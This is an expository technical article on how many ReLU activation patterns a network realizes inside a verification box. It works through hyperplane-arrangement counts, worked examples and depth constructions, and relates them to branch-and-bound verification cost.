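# How many activation patterns a ReLU network realizes inside a verification region, and what that means for branch-and-bound

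## ReLU networks, input regions and activation patterns

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a trained network for every input in some set. Testing checks only one input at a time, and the set is usually infinite. Such proofs are needed where a wrong output can have serious consequences. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and proved, for example, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

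Those networks each have 300 ReLU neurons, which are either on or off at any given input. That gives 2^300 possible combinations, roughly 2 × 10^90, which is too many for any computer to check. Usually, though, only a small fraction of them occur within the small set of inputs that a verifier examines. This only partly supports the conclusion that the proofs must be short.

### The network and the property

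A rectified linear unit (ReLU) neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, its bias. The result, z, is the neuron's *pre-activation*. The neuron outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is on at an input where z > 0 and off where z ≤ 0.

A feed-forward network arranges such neurons in layers, each of which reads only the outputs of the layer before. With a weight matrix Wₖ and a bias vector bₖ for layer k,

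zₖ = Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  hₖ = max(0, zₖ),

where h₀ is the input x and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The last layer has no ReLU and passes its weighted sum straight out.

The *verification region* X is the set of inputs over which the verifier must prove the property. It is usually a box around one input a, containing every x whose coordinates each lie within ε of the matching coordinate of a. If a is a photograph, X contains every version of it in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε. The property has the form f(x) > 0 for all x in X, where f outputs a single number.

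Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed how to express a wide range of properties as the condition that a network's single output is positive everywhere in X. Suppose that a classifier should give the correct label a higher score than some other label everywhere in X. One extra layer subtracts the second score from the first, and the property holds exactly when the smallest value of the difference over X is positive. For many rival labels at once, a few more layers compute the smallest of the differences. Verification then requires only the sign of one minimum. Katz and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. All the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

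### Which neurons can switch inside the region

Many ReLUs never change state inside X, so they cause no difficulty. To find them, a verifier computes two numbers l and u for every neuron such that l ≤ z ≤ u at every input in X. Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. To get l, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of the incoming value and each negative weight by the upper bound, then adds the products and the bias. To get u, it swaps the lower and upper bounds.

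Current tools, such as the one in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), use the bounds to classify neurons in the same way as older tools. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs zero. If l < 0 < u, the bounds allow both states and the neuron is *unstable*. We write n for the number of unstable neurons.

When X is a box, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer because the input coordinates vary independently. From the second layer on, it may overestimate the range, because the neurons feeding a later layer all depend on the same inputs and cannot always reach their extremes together (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018, *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*). For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two first-layer neurons with outputs ReLU(x) and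 ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron with pre-activation z = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each first-layer output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds z between −0.5 and 1.5 and classifies the neuron as unstable. But the two outputs always add up to |x|, which is at most 1, so z actually ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and the neuron is on for every x between −1 and 1.

Such a neuron is *falsely unstable*, meaning that it never changes sign in X but the bounds are too loose to show this. A *truly unstable* neuron is on for some inputs in X and off for others. The looseness compounds in deep networks, and Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) observed in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) partly reduces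 this looseness by treating any neuron already known to be always on as a linear term. Later neurons can then be expressed through values further back, where less of the dependence has been lost.

An exact test for unstable neurons exists but is computationally demanding. The procedure in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) solves two mixed-integer linear programs per neuron, one for the smallest pre-activation and one for the largest. These are optimization problems with linear constraints in which some variables must take whole values, here 0 for off and 1 for on. If the solver finds no solution, the procedure uses a looser bound, which is still valid but may leave an always-on or always-off neuron classified as unstable. Tightening the bounds can reclassify an unstable neuron as always on or always off, but never the reverse. The proofs in *PREMAP*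 (2024), a paper on approximating the set of inputs behind a given output, depend on this property. The unstable count n therefore depends partly on the verifier. A better bounding method can lower it, but not below the number of truly unstable neurons, which depends only on the network and X.

### Activation patterns and the pieces of the input space

An *activation pattern* assigns a state, on or off, to every ReLU neuron in the network. A pattern is *realized* if at least one input in X produces it, and the *realized count* R is the number of realized patterns. An assignment of states to some or all of the neurons is *infeasible* if no input in X produces it. Always-on and always-off neurons keep the same state throughout X, so realized patterns can differ only in the n unstable neurons, and R is at most 2^n.

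Activation patterns matter because fixing one removes every nonlinearity from the network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write this out by replacing the maximum in each layer with a diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Only matrix multiplication and addition remain, so the output and every pre-activation are affine functions of the input (linear functions plus a constant).

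Their example has two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three neurons with all biases zero. The first-layer pre-activations are x, y and −y. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are that layer's outputs, the second-layer pre-activations are −h₁ + h₂ − h₃, h₂ and h₃, and the network adds the first and third of the resulting outputs and subtracts the second. When the pattern is on, on, off in both layers, the first layer outputs x, y and 0, the second outputs y − x, y and 0, and the network outputs (y − x) − y = −x. These states hold only where 0 < x < y, and the network equals −x throughout that wedge of the plane.

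Each neuron's state likewise adds one linear inequality on the input, so the inputs that share a pattern form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. This set is called an *activation region*. Minimizing an affine function over the part of it inside X is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. If the program has no solution, the pattern is infeasible. If the minimum is positive, the property holds for every input with that pattern, and if it is zero or less, the solver has found a counterexample. Solving one linear program for each of the 2^n patterns settles any verification question, but 20 unstable neurons require about a million programs and 40 require about a trillion.

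*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) criticizes much of the literature for confusing activation regions with *linear regions*. It defines linear regions by the function alone, as the connected pieces of input space that remain after removing every input at which the network's gradient jumps. Neighbouring activation regions can merge into one linear region. If an entire layer is off, the output is constant whatever the earlier layers do, so many patterns give the same function. Linear regions need not be convex, and there are never more of them than activation regions. For typical weights the two counts are close, since most activation regions have their own gradient. A verifier that splits neurons into cases works with patterns, so the relevant count here is the number of activation regions.

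The count also depends on how boundaries are treated. The six-neuron network above has 64 possible patterns and realizes seven over the whole plane, but has only three linear regions. Two of the seven patterns occur only on a ray, because the neurons with pre-activations y and −y switch at the same line, and both are off on that line. Hanin and Rolnick exclude such patterns by requiring every pre-activation to be strictly positive or strictly negative. Stargalla and colleagues count them, and list six definitions of a region that can all give different numbers. The discrepancy is small when weights are not so exactly aligned.

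The boundaries between activation regions lie where some neuron's pre-activation is zero. For a first-layer neuron, this set is a hyperplane (a line with two inputs, a plane with three). For a later neuron, it is a *bent hyperplane*, which is flat inside each activation region of the earlier layers and can bend only where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. For example, suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1. Where x and y are both positive, its boundary is the diagonal line x + y = 1. Where y is negative, ReLU(y) is zero and the boundary is the vertical line x = 1. Similarly, where x is negative, the boundary is the horizontal line y = 1.

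### Two neurons on a square

Why should a pattern be infeasible when each neuron can switch freely on its own? Two first-layer neurons on a square are enough to show it. Let X be the square in which both inputs x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, and let neurons P and Q have the pre-activations

p = x₁ + 4x₂ − 2,  q = −x₁ + 4x₂ + 2.

Over the square, p ranges from −7 to 3 and q from −3 to 7, so both neurons are truly unstable and their signs allow up to four patterns. The line p = 0 crosses the upper half of the square and the line q = 0 crosses the lower half. They meet at (2, 0), outside the square, so they cut it into three pieces and only three of the four patterns occur.

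| P | Q | Input in the square that produces the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 1), where p = 2 and q = 6 |
| off | on | (0, 0), where p = −2 and q = 2 |
| off | off | (0, −1), where p = −6 and q = −2 |
| on | off | none |

The same result follows from the difference q − p = 4 − 2x₁, which is at least 2 everywhere in the square, so Q is on wherever P is. The missing pattern does appear in larger squares. If the square runs from −ε to ε, then up to ε = 0.4 neither line enters its interior, both neurons are stable and R = 1. Between 0.4 and 2, both neurons are unstable and R = 3. Once ε exceeds 2, the square contains the point where the lines cross, and all four patterns occur. At (3, 0), for example, p = 1 and q = −1.

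The toy network that Swisa and Katz (2025) use as a running example in *Learning to Split* has the same feature. Its two lines meet on the edge of the input box, and one of the four patterns cannot occur.

### Relaxation and branch-and-bound

Verifiers avoid going through patterns one by one by reasoning about many of them at once, with a *relaxation*: a larger convex set that replaces the exact ReLU behaviour so that bounds are quick to compute. The standard one comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, it lets the output h take any value that satisfies

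h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u, and it shrinks as the bounds tighten. Many fast tools keep the upper edge and replace the two lower ones with a single line.

If a triangle replaces every unstable ReLU, minimizing f becomes one linear program. The program's minimum is at most the true minimum, so a positive value proves the property but a negative one is inconclusive. The same program also tightens bounds inside the network. For the falsely unstable neuron above, the triangles give ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. These bounds sum to 1, so z ≥ 0.5 and the neuron is stable.

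When the relaxed minimum is negative, the verifier divides the problem. Bunel and colleagues describe most complete verifiers, meaning those that can in principle always reach an answer, as versions of one procedure, *branch-and-bound*:

1. Take an open case, starting with the whole of X and no neuron fixed.
2. Compute a lower bound on f for that case with a relaxation.
3. Close the case if the bound is positive, or if the constraints have no solution and the partial assignment is therefore infeasible. Stop with a counterexample if an actual input gives f ≤ 0.
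4. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron, split the case into one where it is on and one where it is off, and return to step 1.

The splits form the *branch-and-bound tree*, and each closed case is a *leaf*. The procedure must end, because once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, nothing is left to relax and the linear program is exact.

The square example shows a complete run of branch-and-bound. Let the network's output be f = ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) + 0.5. Since q is always larger than p, the true minimum is 0.5 and the property f > 0 holds. For P the upper edge of the triangle is 0.3p + 2.1, and the first linear program returns a minimum of −1. This minimum is at (1, −0.25), where p = −2. The true output of P there is 0, but the triangle allows 1.5. The bound is negative, so the verifier has to split.

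Suppose branch-and-bound splits P first. With P off, f is ReLU(q) + 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so this case closes. With P on, f is at least q − p + 0.5 = 4.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 2.5, so this case closes too. The tree has two leaves, although three patterns occur in the square, because the leaf with P off covers both states of Q.

If the verifier instead splits Q first and keeps its original bounds on p, the relaxed minimum stays at −1 whether Q is on or off, so the verifier must split P in both cases. This gives four leaves. No input in the square produces the leaf with P on and Q off, but the verifier closes that leaf only after finding that its linear program has no solution. If the verifier had recomputed the bounds on p after fixing Q off, it would have found that p is at most −2 there, avoided splitting P in that case, and finished with three leaves.

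## How many sign patterns a single layer produces inside a box

In the square example, two lines cut the square into three pieces, and the two neurons realized three of the four patterns. Likewise, in a first layer of any size with d inputs and n unstable neurons, the n neuron boundaries are hyperplanes that cut the box X into pieces. All inputs in one piece share a pattern, and no two pieces have the same pattern because activation regions are convex, so the number of patterns equals the number of pieces. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the first layer on a box, so all n neurons are truly unstable.

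R here leaves out patterns that occur only on a boundary, as Hanin and Rolnick do.

### Hyperplanes in the whole input space

The pieces are easier to count without the box. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines in a plane, and we can add them one at a time. A new line starts in one piece, enters another each time it crosses an older line, and splits every piece it passes through. The third line crosses two older lines and adds three pieces, and the fourth crosses three and adds four. One, two, three and four lines give 2, 4, 7 and 11 pieces, and n lines give 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2.

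This argument comes from the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Basic definitions, the intersection poset and the characteristic polynomial* and assumes that the lines are in *general position*, meaning that no two are parallel and no three pass through one point. With d inputs, general position means that any p ≤ d hyperplanes meet in a set of dimension d − p and no d + 1 share a point. Wang (2022) notes in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* that sufficiently random weights and biases put the boundaries in general position with probability 1.

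The same counting works in any dimension. A new hyperplane H splits exactly those existing pieces that it passes through, and there are as many of these as there are pieces into which the older hyperplanes cut H itself. H has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Writing r(n, d) for the number of pieces that n hyperplanes in general position make in d dimensions,

r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

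For example, three planes cut ordinary space into eight pieces. A fourth plane meets them in three lines, which cut the fourth plane into seven patches. Each patch splits one of the eight pieces in two, so the total becomes 15.

Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i things from n. These numbers obey the same rule, C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1), and it follows that

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

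This sum is the general-position case of Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 theorem, which counts the pieces for any set of hyperplanes. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties of the intersection poset and graphical arrangements* implies that the count depends only on which hyperplanes meet one another, not on their angles or distances. Combining the theorem with an older formula by Hassler Whitney gives a version that is easy to use by hand. The rank of a subset of the hyperplanes is the number of independent directions among its weight vectors. Each subset that has a common point, including the empty subset, contributes +1 to the count if its size minus its rank is even and −1 if it is odd.

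In general position every such subset has rank equal to its size, so each contributes +1 and the total is the sum above. Any departure from general position lowers the total. The notes give an example with four lines, two of them parallel and three passing through one point. The empty subset contributes 1, the four single lines 4, the five crossing pairs 5, and the triple −1, for a total of 9 pieces instead of the 11 in general position.

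A layer with zero biases is a common exception to general position, because all its boundaries pass through the origin. Hanin and Rolnick point out that this can only reduce the number of regions. For one layer, a construction in the lecture notes gives the exact count. It starts with n − 1 hyperplanes in d − 1 dimensions, adds one coordinate and one hyperplane, and makes all n hyperplanes pass through the origin, which exactly doubles the number of pieces. A layer with zero biases and otherwise typical weights therefore has 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)] patterns.

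### Few inputs and many neurons

With 50 neurons and five inputs, the sum is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936,

while 2^50 is about 1.13 × 10^15. Only one pattern in about 475 million occurs anywhere in the input space, however large the box. At a thousand linear programs per second, a verifier could check every realized pattern in 40 minutes, whereas checking all the patterns on paper would take more than 35,000 years. (The 40 minutes leaves out the work of finding the realized patterns, which takes an algorithm that lists regions.) If the biases are all zero, the number falls to 463,052.

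The last term of the sum makes up 89% of the total. When neurons far outnumber inputs, Hanin and Rolnick approximate the whole sum by n^d/d!, where n is the number of neurons and d the number of inputs. This gives about 2.6 million here. The count then grows like n^d, so each additional input raises it steeply.

| Inputs | Patterns of 50 neurons in general position | Share of 2^50 |
|---|---|---|
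| 1 | 51 | 1 in 22 trillion |
| 2 | 1,276 | 1 in 880 billion |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 1 in 475 million |
| 10 | 1.34 × 10^10 | 1 in 84,000 |
| 25 | 6.26 × 10^14 | 56% |
| 50 or more | 1.13 × 10^15 | all |

Ten inputs already allow 13 billion patterns, and 25 inputs allow more than half of everything.

When d is at least n, the sum contains every C(n, i) from i = 0 to i = n, and these add up to 2^n. With four inputs, one to four neurons have 2, 4, 8 and 16 patterns, but five neurons have 31 instead of 32. All 2^n patterns occur when n ≤ d because n hyperplanes in general position then have linearly independent weight vectors, so the equations z₁ = v₁, …, zₙ = vₙ have a solution x for any values v₁, …, vₙ, and therefore for any combination of signs.

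When inputs outnumber unstable neurons, the input dimension does not lower the bound. A 28 by 28 grey-scale image has 784 inputs, so if 200 first-layer neurons are unstable, the formula gives only the trivial bound of 2^200. Hanin and Rolnick's average-case theorem for deep networks also gives a bound of 2 to the number of neurons when inputs outnumber neurons. If few patterns occur for such a network, the box must be limiting them.

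### Counting inside the box

The solution x of those equations may lie far outside X, so a count for the box must consider where the hyperplanes meet. Suppose the hyperplanes are in general position and K is an open convex region, such as the interior of the box. Then the number of pieces into which the hyperplanes cut K equals the number of subsets of the hyperplanes that share a point in K, including the empty subset.

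The proof is by induction on the number of hyperplanes. With no hyperplanes, there is one piece and one subset, the empty one. We then assume the rule holds for every smaller number of hyperplanes, in any dimension, and add a hyperplane H.

1. The old pieces match the subsets that do not contain H, by assumption.
2. H adds one piece for every old piece that it passes through. An old piece is convex, so it meets H in a single patch, and the number of added pieces is the number of patches.
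3. The patches are the pieces into which the older hyperplanes cut the part of H inside K. This part is itself an open convex region, with one dimension fewer, so the rule applies to it. There is one patch for every set of older hyperplanes that share a point of H inside K.
4. Putting H into each of those sets gives exactly the subsets that contain H and share a point inside K.

If H misses K, there are no patches and no subsets containing H, and the count stays the same.

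For the two-neuron square, the empty subset and the two single lines count, but the pair does not, because the lines meet at (2, 0). The rule therefore gives the three pieces found earlier.

Zaslavsky proved a more general version that also covers hyperplanes not in general position. Dorpalen-Barry, Kim and Reiner (2019), in *Whitney Numbers for Poset Cones*, state it for any region whose sides belong to the set of hyperplanes. In their example, two of five lines bound a region in the plane, the other three cross it, and one pair of those three meets inside it, which gives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 pieces. The theorem applies to a box if the hyperplanes containing its 2d sides are added to the neurons' hyperplanes. These contribute nothing to the sum because they don't meet the box's interior.

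A crossing that lies only on the surface of the box does not count. The running example in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) has the pre-activations x₁ − x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ + 1 on the square from −1 to 1. Their zero lines meet at (0, −1), on the bottom edge. If that crossing counted, the rule would give four patterns, but only three occur, because the first neuron can be on while the second is off only if x₂ < −1. In *Inside-Out Polytopes* (2005), a paper on counting grid points in a polytope cut by hyperplanes, Beck and Zaslavsky exclude such cases with a condition called transversality. It requires every intersection of hyperplanes that touches the closed polytope to reach its interior as well.

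The rule also shows why the number of inputs matters in the first place. Suppose that no point inside the box lies on more than k boundaries. Then only subsets of at most k neurons count, and

R ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k).

This is the formula for the whole space with k in place of d. In general position, k is at most d, but it can be much smaller. If 50 neurons take a 784-pixel image as input and no three of their boundaries meet inside the box, then R is at most 1,276, the same bound as for 50 neurons with two inputs.

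### The smallest possible count

If no two boundaries meet inside the box, only the empty subset and the n single hyperplanes count under the rule, so R = n + 1. This is the minimum for n truly unstable neurons with distinct boundaries, even if the boundaries are not in general position.

To see why, call two pieces neighbours if they share a stretch of one boundary. Crossing that stretch flips exactly one neuron, because the boundaries are distinct. The places where two boundaries meet have at least two dimensions fewer than the box, so a path between any two pieces can go around them and cross the boundaries one at a time. We can therefore reach every piece from any other by moving between neighbours. Suppose we visit all R pieces this way and record which neuron flips each time we reach a new piece. The list has R − 1 entries. A neuron missing from the list would have the same state in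 every piece, but a truly unstable neuron is on in some pieces and off in others. All n neurons must therefore appear in the list, so R − 1 ≥ n.

With one input, each neuron's boundary is a single point, and n distinct points cut an interval into n + 1 pieces, so the minimum and maximum number of sign patterns are equal. Neurons that share a boundary change sign at the same points, so the minimum depends on the number of distinct boundaries.

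### 64 neurons, 64 inputs

When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the possible range for R runs from n + 1 to 2^n. The following made-up layer reaches both ends with the same weights. It has 64 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and 64 neurons with pre-activations

zᵢ = hᵢ · x − t,

where hᵢ is row i of a 64 by 64 *Hadamard matrix*, t is a number that all neurons share, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A Hadamard matrix has only the entries 1 and −1, and any two of its rows have dot product zero, so they agree in exactly half of their positions. One way to build it starts with the single entry 1 and doubles the matrix six times. Each doubling places four copies of the current matrix in a square and reverses the signs of the copy at the bottom right. The first column then contains only 1s.

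Since each input lies between −1 and 1, hᵢ · x can take any value from −64 to 64. Neuron i is truly unstable for any t strictly between −64 and 64.

Let t = 0, and choose any combination of signs s₁, …, s₆₄, each 1 or −1. Set

x = (s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + s₆₄h₆₄)/64.

Every coordinate of x is a sum of 64 terms, each 1/64 or −1/64, so it lies between −1 and 1 and x is in the box. The dot product of hᵢ with x is sᵢ, because hᵢ has dot product 64 with itself and zero with every other row. Neuron i is therefore on if sᵢ = 1 and off if sᵢ = −1, so all 2^64 patterns (about 1.8 × 10^19) occur.

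Now let t = 32. Neuron i has a pre-activation between −96 and 32, so all 64 neurons are still truly unstable. For two different neurons i and j, add the two dot products:

hᵢ · x + hⱼ · x = (hᵢ + hⱼ) · x.

The vector hᵢ + hⱼ is zero in the 32 positions where the rows differ and 2 or −2 in the 32 positions where they agree, so hᵢ·x + hⱼ·x is at most 64 in the box. If both neurons were on, each dot product would exceed 32 and their sum would exceed 64, so no two neurons can be on together. That leaves at most 65 patterns, one with every neuron off and 64 with exactly one on. All 65 occur, because at x = 0 every pre-activation is −32, and at x = hᵢ neuron i has pre-activation 64 − 32 = 32 while every other neuron has −32. So R = 65, which is the minimum n + 1.

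The conflict is easiest to see at the corners of the box, where every input is 1 or −1. A corner x turns on neuron i only if it matches hᵢ in at least 49 of the 64 positions, and the same holds for neuron j and hⱼ. If x turned on both, it would differ from each row in at most 15 positions, so the two rows could differ from each other in at most 30. They differ in 32, so no corner turns on both neurons.

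When t goes from 0 to 32, R falls from 2^64 to 65, although the weights, the number of inputs and the number of unstable neurons stay the same. In the whole input space, all 2^64 patterns occur for either value of t. At t = 0, all 64 boundaries pass through the centre of the box. At t = 32, they all pass through the point (32, 0, …, 0), far outside the box, and no two of them meet in the box's interior.

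In the same layer with t = 32 and inputs between −ε and ε, the size of the box limits how many neurons can be on together. If k neurons are on, the sum of their rows has a dot product with x greater than 32k. The rows are orthogonal, so their sum has length 8√k, and x has length at most 8ε. The dot product is therefore at most 64ε√k, so k must be smaller than 4ε². For ε = 2, at most 15 neurons can be on together.

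| Half-width ε | Realized patterns |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 1 |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | 65 |
| 2 | at most 2.2 × 10^14 |
| above 32 | all 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 |

The last row is exact. The 64 weight rows add up to a vector with 64 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, so all the neurons can be on together only if the first input exceeds 32. Between ε = 1 and ε = 2 the limit on R rises from 65 to more than 200 trillion, which suggests that the count may be sensitive to the perturbation size a verifier has to cover.

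### What lowers the count and what lets it reach 2^n

All 2^n patterns occur in the box exactly when the n weight vectors are linearly independent and some input inside the box makes all n pre-activations zero. These conditions are sufficient because an arbitrarily small move from that input can give the neurons any combination of signs.

They are also necessary. If all 2^n patterns occur, then for every combination of the other neurons' signs there are two inputs whose patterns differ only in neuron 1. Somewhere on the line segment between them z₁ is zero, and the other neurons keep their signs. This gives inputs with z₁ = 0 and every pattern of the remaining neurons. Repeating the step for neuron 2, then neuron 3 and so on, gives an input where every pre-activation is zero. If the weight vectors were linearly dependent, some nontrivial weighted combination of the pre-activations would be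 constant over the box. One pattern would make it positive and the opposite pattern would make it negative, so both could not occur.

A layer with more neurons than inputs cannot have linearly independent weight vectors, because d-dimensional space contains at most d independent vectors. Correlated weights can make the vectors dependent with any number of inputs. If a layer's weight vectors span only r dimensions, its pre-activations depend on the input through r numbers, and the lecture notes show that the regions are those of an arrangement in r dimensions, extended along the remaining directions. Fifty neurons that take 784 pixels as input through a weight matrix of rank 5 therefore have at most 2,369,936 patterns, the same bound as with five inputs.

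Exact dependence is a strong requirement, but two neurons with merely similar weights can also exclude a pattern. Let the box have half-width ε around the origin, and let neurons 1 and 2 have weight vectors w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂. Then

z₂ − z₁ = (w₂ − w₁) · x + b₂ − b₁.

The dot product on the right is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w₂ − w₁. If b₂ − b₁ is larger than this bound, neuron 2 is on whenever neuron 1 is. This is why the pattern with P on and Q off is missing in the square example. A smaller difference in bias is enough when the weights are more alike or the box is smaller.

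The rows of a Hadamard matrix, in contrast, are completely uncorrelated, but at t = 32 they still produce the minimum number of patterns because the neurons have no common zero in the box. For a box around an input a, a common zero means that a single change to a, smaller than ε in every coordinate, brings all n pre-activations to zero together. An unstable neuron only needs some change of that size to bring its own pre-activation to zero, and different neurons may need changes in opposite directions in the same coordinates. The layer can produce all 2^n patterns when its weights and biases put a close to the zero of every neuron at once, relative to ε. If most of the unstable neurons switch only near the surface of the box, each in a different corner, R can stay close to n + 1 even with thousands of inputs.

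## What depth adds: the exponential maximum and the typical count

In a single layer every neuron's boundary is flat, so a straight line through the input space crosses it at most once. A neuron in a later layer has a bent boundary, which the same line can cross several times. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example with one input x. Two first-layer neurons output ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x), and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation

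4 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(1 − x) − 3.

The second-layer neuron's input equals −2x − 1 when x is negative, 2x − 1 between 0 and 1, and 4x − 3 above 1. The neuron is on below −1/2, off between −1/2 and 1/2, and on again above 1/2. The three neurons switch at −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1, which gives five patterns. With one input, three neurons in a single layer can produce at most four.

### Folding an interval

The extra switches multiply when every layer folds its input in the same way. Matus Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) uses such a construction to separate deep networks from shallow ones. Its building block is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU neurons compute it there:

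m(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, m(x) lies between 0 and 1, as x does, so the next layer can apply the same map to it. While x runs once from 0 to 1, m(x) runs up and back down, so the second layer's input crosses the fold twice, and the third layer's input crosses it four times. After L layers the output has 2^L straight pieces.

In each fold, the neuron with output ReLU(x − 1/2) switches wherever its input equals 1/2. That happens at one point for the first fold, two for the second and four for the third. The table gives this neuron's state in each of the three folds.

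| Input between | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/8 | off | off | off |
| 1/8 and 1/4 | off | off | on |
| 1/4 and 3/8 | off | on | on |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | off | on | off |
| 1/2 and 5/8 | on | on | off |
| 5/8 and 3/4 | on | on | on |
| 3/4 and 7/8 | on | off | on |
| 7/8 and 1 | on | off | off |

All eight combinations occur. The other neuron in each fold receives a value that is never negative, so it is on everywhere except at isolated points. The network therefore has L truly unstable neurons and realizes all 2^L of their patterns with a single input, whereas a single layer with one input and L neurons realizes L + 1. (Interval arithmetic would also classify the other neuron as unstable from the second fold on, because it bounds the value passed on between −2 and 2.) Low input dimension keeps the count small in one layer, but not necessarily in a deep network.

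Even a small verification region can contain exponentially many patterns. Twenty folds divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,048,576 pieces of equal width, and a box of half-width 0.01 inside it contains about 21,000 of them. The last 14 folds all switch somewhere in such a box, as do one or two of the first six, so n is 15 or 16. Between about a third and two thirds of the 2^n patterns occur.

No network can do better on a line with one truly unstable neuron per layer. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove that along any line segment, in an input space of any dimension, a ReLU network with layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons has at most

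(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_L + 1)

pieces. On each piece left by the earlier layers, every pre-activation in the next layer is an affine function of the position on the segment, so it reaches zero at most once. A layer of nₖ neurons therefore divides each piece into at most nₖ + 1. For 300 neurons in one layer the limit is 301, and for six layers of 50 it is about 17.6 billion. Serra and colleagues showed that networks with one input and at least three neurons in every layer can reach the limit exactly.

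### The largest counts with several inputs

With more inputs, a layer can fold every coordinate, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). In a network with d inputs and L layers of w neurons, each layer assigns p neurons to each coordinate, where p is w/d rounded down. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima, 2025) gives the weights explicitly. The pre-activations for a coordinate x are px, 2px − 2, 2px − 4 and so on up to 2px − 2(p − 1), and the next layer adds the outputs with alternating signs. For p = 3, the result rises from 0 to 1 over the first third of the interval [0, 1], falls back to 0 over the second and rises to 1 again over the last.

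Each such layer maps p^d small cubes onto the whole cube, so any cut that a later layer makes appears in all of them. The last layer cuts the cube into as many pieces as one layer can. The maximum number of linear regions is therefore at least

p^(d(L − 1)) × [C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, d)],

and the number of activation regions is no smaller. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For that shape p is 10 and the formula gives 10^25 × 2,369,936, or about 2.4 × 10^31. A fold with one more piece in each coordinate, which Serra and colleagues found, raises this to about 2.6 × 10^32.

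Nakahara and colleagues proved that the maximum still grows exponentially with depth even if every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1. They build larger weights by adding up copies of the same neuron.

The upper bound of Serra and colleagues comes from following one activation region through the layers. Inside a region of the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are flat, and the one-layer count applies with the rank of those boundaries in place of d. This rank cannot exceed the number of independent directions in which the previous layer's output can move as the input varies over the region. The output of a layer with j neurons on can move in at most j directions, since the other neurons output zero, and no later layer can restore a lost direction. Keeping track of the losses gives a bound on the number of regions:

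the sum of C(n₁, j₁) × … × C(n_L, j_L) over all j₁, …, j_L in which each jₗ is at most d, at most nₗ, and at most nₖ − jₖ for every earlier layer k.

With five inputs and layers of 50 neurons, only the condition jₗ ≤ 5 restricts the sum, so it equals 2,369,936^6, or about 1.8 × 10^38.

| 300 neurons, five inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| One layer, maximum | 2.0 × 10^10 |
| Six layers of 50, known construction | 2.6 × 10^32 |
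| Six layers of 50, upper bound | 1.8 × 10^38 |
| Patterns on paper | 2.0 × 10^90 |

If a network has more inputs than any layer has neurons, the limits nₖ − jₖ determine the bound, and narrow early layers reduce it. For two layers, the bound is C(n₁ + n₂, 0) + … + C(n₁ + n₂, n₁). This gives 4,192,510 for 18 neurons in the first layer and four in the second, but only 9,109 if the layer of four comes first. If the first layer has one neuron, all the later boundaries are parallel in the input space, because the later layers receive only a single number.

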